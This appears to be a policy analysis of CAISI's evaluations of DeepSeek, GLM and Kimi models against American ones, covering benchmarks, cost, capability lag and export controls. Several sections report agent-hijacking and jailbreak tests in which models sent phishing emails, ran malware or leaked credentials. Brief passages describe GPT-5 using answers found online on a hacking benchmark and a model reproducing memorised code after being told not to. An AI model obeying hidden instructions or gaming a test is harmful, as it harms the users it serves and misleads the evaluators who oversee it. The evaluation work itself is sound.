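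The White House plan calls for changing the government's cybersecurity incident response manuals to require agencies' security chiefs to consult the center, among others, "as appropriate". The plan's export-control passages contain no similar requirement.

Another passage recommends that regulators, over time, "explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law to AI systems." The surrounding text is about the reliability of AI in regulated industries, and the passage was probably not written with export licenses in mind. Read broadly, though, it could also cover BIS, which applies existing law. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the center's evaluations could prompt other agencies to write regulations, especially where they reveal risks that existing rules could address. A test result could contribute to an export control in this way.

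The plan also explains why a government preoccupied with China would keep testing American models. The White House reasoned that American models were ahead, so adversaries would probably soon have the dangerous capabilities found in them. If a test shows that a new American model can break into a power company's network, defenders get some warning before a Chinese model can do the same. Because such a test serves both safety and competition, it is hard to infer the center's purpose just from its decision to run one.

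### Testing under a new name, or a turn to competition

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the renaming. Its president, Brad Carson, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson pointed to the evaluations and the work on security vulnerabilities, and he read the inclusion of both domestic and foreign models as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible. He also asked lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority.

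Carvão and colleagues saw the change as a move away from long-term risks and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. They noted that in March 2025 OpenAI had proposed remaking the institute as a "front door" to the federal government for AI companies. Three months later Commerce described the center as industry's "primary point of contact". The two descriptions are closely similar, but that doesn't show that Commerce took the idea from OpenAI. A single point of contact can also make it easier for a developer to hand over a model for testing.

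An analysis of the 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan found that close to 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41 percent of the submissions from large technology companies favored faster development. Those figures are good evidence of a gap between industry and civil society, but weaker evidence about the center, because the comments were about AI policy in general and came in before the renaming.

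The center's work over the following year supports Carson on testing and his critics on priorities. The evidence on staffing is the weakest, because the February 2025 reports were predictions and don't establish how many testers left. By December the center had offices in San Francisco and Washington and was recruiting software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity experts and biologists, but not economists or trade specialists. Those are the people a testing laboratory would hire, although the recruiting page doesn't show how many positions the center filled.

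The agreements are better documented. In September 2025 the center reported that it and the British government's AI Security Institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the center had helped American developers in this area "for the last year", a period that began well before the renaming. OpenAI's examples of the joint work included attempts to get around its safeguards against biological misuse, which suggests that the center had not given up on safety.

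The language around the agreements changed. In 2024, NIST promised "safe and trustworthy AI innovation" in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. A year later it was promoting "secure AI innovation". By May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, the center had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios didn't report which terms had changed, so the extent of the revision is unclear. The new agreements still allowed for evaluations before public release. Axios also noted that the center had continued testing, although people had expected it to pivot from safety to acceleration.

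The December page lists the center's other output, including tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It also lists reports and memos comparing American and foreign AI, measurements of foreign political bias, and "uplift studies" of productivity. In safety research an uplift study usually measures how much a model helps an amateur do something dangerous, but the center's looked at how much AI helps people do ordinary work. The memos could well have reached BIS, but the page mentions neither the bureau nor export controls.

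NIST also published guidance on the statistics of model evaluations. It started an initiative on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, so that people would adopt them "with confidence". In May 2026 it also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had begun with more than 280 organizations, and cited the Action Plan as one reason for its new direction.

Carson was right that the testing would continue, and Carvão and colleagues were right that the priorities had changed. The change is clearest in what the White House wanted the center to publish. The Action Plan calls for the center to test American models "in partnership" with their developers and doesn't mention publishing the results. It also calls for the center to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

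The center has a practical reason to treat American and Chinese models differently, since it needs the goodwill of American developers to get early access to their models but can test a Chinese open-weight model without its developer's goodwill. Still, a reader who sees only the published evaluations will learn much more about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of American ones, even if every test is sound. The center published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, about two months after the plan came out.

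## The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The center released its 69-page report on DeepSeek on September 30, 2025 (Mireles, 2025, *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. The center wrote it in response to the Action Plan's order to test Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary promoted it himself.

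### The models and the tests

The center tested three DeepSeek models: R1, which made the company famous in January 2025; an update called R1-0528; and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Some were public, and others the center had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

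The center ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). Its results therefore apply to the models anyone can download and don't cover how DeepSeek's servers handle users' data. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so outsiders normally reach them through their developers' services. If those developers screened requests, the American models' scores would include that extra protection.

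### Capability

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, gives scores for six of the seven models on eight benchmarks. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
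| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

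GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but the margin varied enormously. It was 33.5 points on Cybench and less than one point on MMLU-Pro.

NIST reported that in software engineering and cybersecurity the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model. This is a relative difference, not a gap of 20 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7 percent of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent, so Opus 4 scored about 12 points higher and solved about 22 percent more tasks (66.7 ÷ 54.8 ≈ 1.22). The same calculation for Cybench gives 84 percent more, close to the upper figure of 80 percent reported by iHLS, a security news site.

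The "best American model" also differs between benchmarks. Opus 4 led on SWE-Bench Verified and GPT-5 led on Cybench. With GPT-5 as the American model, the lead on SWE-Bench Verified falls to 15 percent.

The other American models did less well against V3.1. It outscored gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and Opus 4 on three, although its lead over Opus 4 in science was only half a point. DeepSeek's models were also improving quickly, from about a quarter of the software tasks solved by R1 to more than half by V3.1.

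GPT-5's result on Cybench needs a small correction. In this benchmark, a model proves that it has broken into a system by submitting a hidden string of text. NIST reported that the center later found three cases in which GPT-5 had used an answer it found online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if these cases were three of the benchmark's 40 tasks in the run behind the published score, counting them as unsolved would lower GPT-5's score by only 7.5 points, to 66 percent, compared with 40 percent for V3.1.

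### What "35 percent less" means

NIST also announced that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks. According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, the models were GPT-5-mini and V3.1, and the center based the comparison on the companies' API prices.

If a batch of tasks costs $1.00 with V3.1, GPT-5-mini would do it for $0.65 at the average saving of 35 percent. V3.1 therefore costs 1.00 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54 times as much, or about 54 percent more. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, understated the difference when it reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35 percent more.

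The figure is for the cost of completing tasks, which depends on both the price of tokens (the small pieces of text by which developers bill) and the number used. A model with cheap tokens can therefore still be expensive to use. For example, at invented prices, a job that takes one model 3 million tokens at $1.00 per million costs $3.00. If a rival model needs only 1.3 million tokens at $1.50 per million, the same job costs $1.95, which is 35 percent less.

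The result doesn't show that American models in general were cheaper, because GPT-5-mini is the small, inexpensive member of its family, and the center chose it to match V3.1's performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the center explained this choice and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The figure also doesn't apply to companies that run V3.1 on their own computers. They pay for hardware and electricity, and whether they save money depends mostly on how much they use the machines.

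Prices can also change faster than a government can report on them. CryptoRank, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that DeepSeek had just released newer models that performed about as well and cost over 50 percent less through its interface. If such a model used as many tokens as V3.1, the $1.00 batch would cost less than $0.50, and GPT-5-mini would be at least 30 percent more expensive. The center didn't test those models. NIST reported that the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and found it cheaper than similar models.

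### Hijacking and jailbreaking

An AI agent that handles email or browses the web has to read text written by strangers. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in that text to get the agent to follow them instead of the user's. NIST describes hijacked agents leaking a user's data or running malicious code.

The center tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions in a simulated environment. Agents based on R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents based on the American frontier models GPT-5 and Opus 4. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login credentials.

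A ratio like this shows little about how often an attack succeeds. Success rates of 12 percent and 1 percent give a factor of 12, and so do 84 percent and 7 percent. If the center divided one average rate by the other, the American rate can't have been above about 8 percent, because the DeepSeek rate can't exceed 100. Daily Security Review gives actual rates for one set of tests, in which V3.1 agents sent phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts and the leading American model sent none.

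In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The requests covered harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. A response isn't necessarily useful to a criminal, so the 94 percent figure is a better measure of compliance than of danger.

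Other testers had already found the same weakness. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 early in 2025, and it blocked none of the harmful prompts (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful responses 26 percent of the time. That is much higher than the 8 percent the center found for American models, probably because the models and attacks differed. But DeepSeek did very badly in both studies, which is hard to attribute to political pressure on the center.

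The hijacking result matters more to an ordinary buyer than the jailbreak result, because the buyer is the victim of a hijacking, while jailbreaks mostly threaten other people. Jailbreaks are also only one way around the safeguards on open-weight models, including American ones, as NIST (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

### Censorship and adoption

To measure political censorship, the center asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. It counted how many Chinese Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading appeared in the answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American reference models, and the pattern held in both English and Chinese. The center was running downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't have caused the difference.

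"Four times as many" again leaves out the starting level. The center's December evaluation gives a rough idea of it, although that evaluation used a larger set of questions and its scores aren't directly comparable. The center called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, yet the model's answers in Chinese agreed with only about 26 percent of the party's talking points on average. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had about the same score.

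The center measured adoption by counting downloads from model-sharing platforms. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the count presumably started from a low base. Downloads are also an imprecise measure of use, since one download can serve millions of users or none.

NIST nevertheless listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek trailed American models. Its December figures support this for open-weight models. In the month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded from the platform Hugging Face a tenth as often as R1 was in its first month, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss must have had more than twice as many downloads as R1.

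### Lutnick's reading of the results

Secretary Lutnick summed up the report in NIST's press release, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that this "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

The data support part of this. The best American model was well ahead in cybersecurity, and the security gap was wide. But "trailing far behind" describes the knowledge tests poorly, and "American AI dominates" doesn't fit gpt-oss, which did worse than V3.1 on most of the published benchmarks. The center was more careful. MeriTalk quotes its disclaimer that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model", whether on a specific task or in general. The center also called its results preliminary and acknowledged "methodological limitations".

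Lutnick went furthest beyond the data when he referred to "foreign AI". The foreign models the center had tested all came from one Chinese company. The results don't show whether a French or Canadian model is dangerous, or that DeepSeek's models were weak because they were foreign. Low spending on safety training would explain the jailbreaking result about as well as foreign origin would.

The report's wording was not neutral either. It called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). That label reflects Washington's view of the developer's government, and no benchmark can confirm it. But the center described the danger more mildly than Lutnick did, saying that the spread of these models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

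Politics clearly influenced the choice of subject and the decision to publish, since the White House had ordered both. There is no comparable evidence that politics changed any score. Some published results, such as the near tie on general knowledge, did not help Lutnick's message.

### The dispute over the comparison

Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He discloses in the essay that he makes uncensored AI models, so he has a stake in how people see open-weight AI, but several of his objections are worth taking seriously.

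Hartford argues that the center compared DeepSeek with the wrong models, leaving out open-weight models such as Llama, from the American company Meta, and Mistral, from France. He says including them would have shown that open models generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones. But the center did include the open-weight model gpt-oss, and found it at least as resistant to hijacking as every DeepSeek model. Unlike the DeepSeek models, it also complied with fewer than half of the malicious requests when the center used its jailbreak. So releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily make its security poor. Still, one model is a small sample, and Llama or Mistral might have done no better than DeepSeek. Hartford also says that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak. He gives no figures, but this could be true of a technique the center didn't use.

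MeriTalk pointed out that the center hadn't included Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has produced misinformation and hateful language, so including it might have made the American side look worse.

Hartford's main complaint is that the center blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's service and downloading its models. Prompts sent to DeepSeek's app go to servers in China. Users who run the downloaded weights themselves keep their data on their own machines, while those who use an outside host depend on that host for privacy. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, also notes that developers can run open-weight models outside the original company's app and keep control of their data environments.

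The center's security findings don't depend on data going to China, though Hartford is right that download counts are not evidence that it does. He suggests running the weights locally and watching the network to see that no traffic appears. That test works for a model that only produces text. But if the user gives the same model access to an email account, a stranger's message can hijack it and make it send the account's contents to an attacker, even when the model runs locally.

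Hartford also says the report contains no evidence that the models have backdoors or secretly send data to their developer. NIST announced no such finding, and the stolen credentials in the hijacking tests went to simulated attackers, not to DeepSeek. The lack of evidence doesn't prove the models are free of backdoors, but anyone who cites the report as proof of Chinese spying is misusing it.

His objection to the cost comparison is weaker. He says the center alleged a higher cost per token and gave no methodology. But the center's claim was about the cost of reaching similar performance, and it explained how it chose the models.

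The center used both public and private benchmarks. Outsiders can't reproduce the private tests, but public questions can end up in a model's training data, so a high score on them may partly reflect memory. Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the public tests, which makes these results easier to check than most government findings about foreign technology.

On censorship, Hartford argues that a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese law will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that this isn't a security vulnerability. Fortune reported that DeepSeek must comply with "core socialist values" under Chinese rules. The center tested for censorship anyway because its mandate, as NIST words it, covers "malign foreign influence" as well as security vulnerabilities. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies defended the report on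 similar grounds. He told Axios that Chinese models were easier to subvert, more likely to push party narratives, and spreading quickly, "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker.

Whether censorship is a security matter depends largely on how the model is used. If a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line on Taiwan, that is a problem for a news service or a diplomat but mostly irrelevant to a company that uses the model to fix code. Reporting censorship separately from security would have been clearer, since a reader of the headline may assume they are the same kind of flaw. Hartford also complains that nobody tested American models for American bias. The center did ask American models its questions about China, but their answers can't show whether they repeat the US government's narratives.

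Critics can fairly say the same of the whole report. It treats American models as the standard that DeepSeek fails to meet, yet these reference models still responded to 8 percent of overtly malicious requests. A report about them would probably have led with that figure.

### Bans on DeepSeek and controls on its chips

NASA and the US Navy had told employees not to use DeepSeek before the center released its report, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an analysis the Washington think tank CSIS published early in Trump's second term. The center's findings therefore didn't prompt those bans, but they could help justify keeping them.

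Members of Congress who supported restricting DeepSeek began using the report almost immediately. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios that he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and help future bills against AI programs that foreign adversaries could use for harm. In June 2026, a letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) mentioned the center's research on security vulnerabilities and cited its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In both cases, lawmakers used the center's work as an argument, but LaHood's comments and the letter did not themselves impose a restriction.

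The evaluation's effect on purchasing offices and BIS is less clear. The center's memorandum with the General Services Administration gives it a way to bring such tests into federal purchasing, and buyers have an obvious reason to ask about resistance to hijacking. BIS could have read the published report, but license reviews are confidential, so the public record doesn't show whether a licensing officer used it.

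BIS would have needed different evidence for a chip control than LaHood needed for a ban on government devices. A device ban protects people who would otherwise use DeepSeek, so the hijacking tests are directly relevant to it. A chip control is meant to limit what DeepSeek can build, and it does not protect an American office that has already installed V3.1.

The capability scores are more relevant to chip controls, but they can support either side. Supporters of strict controls can argue that DeepSeek trails because it lacks the best chips, while opponents can point out that it got this close despite the controls. People were already having this argument in early 2025, after R1 came out. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that DeepSeek showed the limits of the export control system. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology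 argued that American restrictions had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

The findings NIST announced can't be used to decide between them, because none concerned the chips DeepSeek had used or how much computing power its training took. A BIS official weighing a sale of 20,000 chips would want to know how much they would improve DeepSeek's next model. To work that out, the official would need an estimate of how DeepSeek's models improve with more computing power, as well as the scores of its finished models.

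## The 2026 evaluations and the measured lag of Chinese models

In 2026 the center reported how many months Chinese models lagged behind American ones, as well as their test scores. A capability lag is the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to reach it. In May the center estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and its later figures for other models ranged from about four to six months. The lag depends heavily on the choice of tests, and it doesn't explain why a Chinese developer is behind. These limits matter because the number is easy to understand, and officials at BIS may be tempted to use it in arguments about chips.

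### How the center arrived at eight months

The center published its evaluation of V4 Pro on May 1, a week after DeepSeek released the model (CAISI, 2026). The evaluation covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, using nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished. The center built one of these, PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

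The scores below are percentages. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 hacking challenges, and the center estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a sample of them.

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | 78 |
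| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

To combine such results into one number, the center borrowed from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

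p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The center estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, seven more than the table shows. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that took partly different tests.

The center reports ability in points, like the Elo ratings of chess players. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would have odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance of success, and GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

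The center judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of models, OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, a gap of 260 days, or 8.5 months. GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly lower than V4 Pro and came out only five weeks before it, but this doesn't shorten the lag, which is measured from the first American model at that level. The center also drew a trend line through the best models of each country, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead.

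The center gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, at 95 percent confidence. If GPT-5 was also at about 800 points, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would change the estimated lag by about two weeks. But the margin doesn't include uncertainty about whether the benchmarks are the right ones. It is also based on describing a model's ability with a single number, which works poorly for a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

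### How the lag changes with the tests

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would make the lag about two months. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for that comparison. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests on which V4 Pro did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

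These steps make it less likely that the center arranged the comparison to flatter American models. So does its finding that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, an awkward result for a department that had promoted American AI as cheaper the year before.

The result still depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. The mathematics tests barely distinguish these models now, because they all score above 90 percent. The center gives each domain equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in its table. If the calculation included no other abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2 counted for as much as all the mathematics tests combined.

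The center's December 2025 scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking show how much a single model's lag can vary by test. NIST called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release on November 6, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. NIST didn't give a lag, but the scores set some limits. On SWE-Bench Verified, Kimi solved 56.2 percent of the tasks, while Opus 4, which Anthropic had released on May 22, solved 66.7 percent. Kimi was therefore at least 5.5 months behind in software engineering. On the SMT mathematics test, Kimi scored 93.1 percent and GPT-5, then three months old, scored 91.8 percent, so Kimi had no measurable lag on that test behind the models in the comparison. On the other mathematics test, OTIS-AIME 2025, Kimi scored 84.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 91.9 percent.

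### Newer models from Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17. The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was similar to GPT-5.2, released on December 11, 2025, a lag of 6.1 months. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, a lag of 4.3 months.

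GLM-5.2's measured lag was more than two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but the two models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share. GLM-5.2 did clearly better only on the hacking challenges, with 39 percent against an estimated 32 percent. The center had also changed its tests. It added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and left out the abstract reasoning domain, including ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. It is unclear how much of the shorter lag came from a better model and how much from different tests.

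The center used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

The safeguard results were less one-sided than those for DeepSeek in 2025. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused to develop an attack when the task had no openly malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

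Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. A week later, the center and its British counterpart published a joint test of the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. The benchmark's most serious result is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

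The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

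The institutes did not give a lag figure for Kimi K3. Its place on their combined cyber scale is based on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models. Scores on this benchmark also vary between reports. The center had given GLM-5.2 only 21 percent earlier that month.

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14 and the model's weights about two weeks later. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that NIST considered it the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity and put it around four months behind leading American systems. This estimate appears to cover only cybersecurity, so it should be compared with GLM-5.2's lag of 4.3 months rather than V4 Pro's lag of eight.

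Private testers disagree about how close GLM-5.3 is to US models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different test. Anthropic found a much smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and its own restricted model, Mythos. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, and Mythos did so in 14 percent. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after being told not to.

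### Why the estimates differ

Several groups tested or ranked GLM-5.2 at about the same time, which makes it a useful case for comparing methods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an independent analysis, used the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai made its own comparison for coding.

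| Source | Tests | Similar American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2.0 or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

The measured lag of the same model thus ranges from two to almost seven months. The two government institutes agree closely where they measured the same thing. AISI measured a longer lag when the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack instead of solving separate problems, but considers this evidence weaker because it used only a few simulated networks. V4 Pro had the same weakness. It matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks, but on the main network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was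 seven months old and not at the frontier for cybersecurity.

On May 29, 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The closed frontier is American and the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this gap isn't identical to the one between American and Chinese models, since some Chinese developers keep their best models closed.

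For every day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This threshold favors open-weight models. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

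The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, as the center did for V4 Pro, puts it 8.4 months behind. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release on November 18, 2025, puts it 5.0 months behind. Both counts are reasonable, but the first measures the time since an American model reached about the same level, and the second the time since one surpassed it. This difference may explain part of the apparent disagreement between Epoch and the center.

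Most of the rest probably comes from public test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model doing the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. For the latest models, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made little difference.

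The published figures fit that pattern well. Epoch relies heavily on public benchmarks and estimated a lag of four to six months, while the center included unpublished benchmarks and estimated eight. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. It adds that American companies sometimes hold back their best models, which would also make the true gap larger than release dates suggest.

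Faulty hosting could bias results in the other direction. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and hosting faults can lower a model's scores. The center avoided this problem with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on cloud servers itself, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the longer lag it measured for V4 Pro.

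The direction of the trend is even less certain than its size. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the center's V4 Pro chart showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady. The news site suggested that the center probably had a political agenda. But the LessWrong analysis, which has no connection to the government, also found that the gap had grown since early 2025. AISI, however, found that the lag in cybersecurity shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It warns against applying this result to other capabilities.

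### What a lag can show about chip controls

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. If open-weight models reach today's best hacking skills in four to seven months, defenders have about that long to fix their systems, whatever the cause of the lag. Policymakers who set chip controls need to know the cause, because the controls are meant to make the lag longer.

Both sides of the chip debate can cite the measured lag, but neither knows how far Chinese models would trail American ones without chip controls. If they would trail by two months, a measured lag of eight months would mean the controls had added six. The same measured lag would mean the controls had added nothing if Chinese models would trail by eight months anyway because American companies have more money and experienced researchers.

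Estimates of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, provide slightly more evidence about the cause of the lag. Epoch estimates about 9.7 × 10^24 operations for V4 Pro and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. This is consistent with a shortage of chips, but it also shows that better methods, copied knowledge, or both can partly make up for a shortage.

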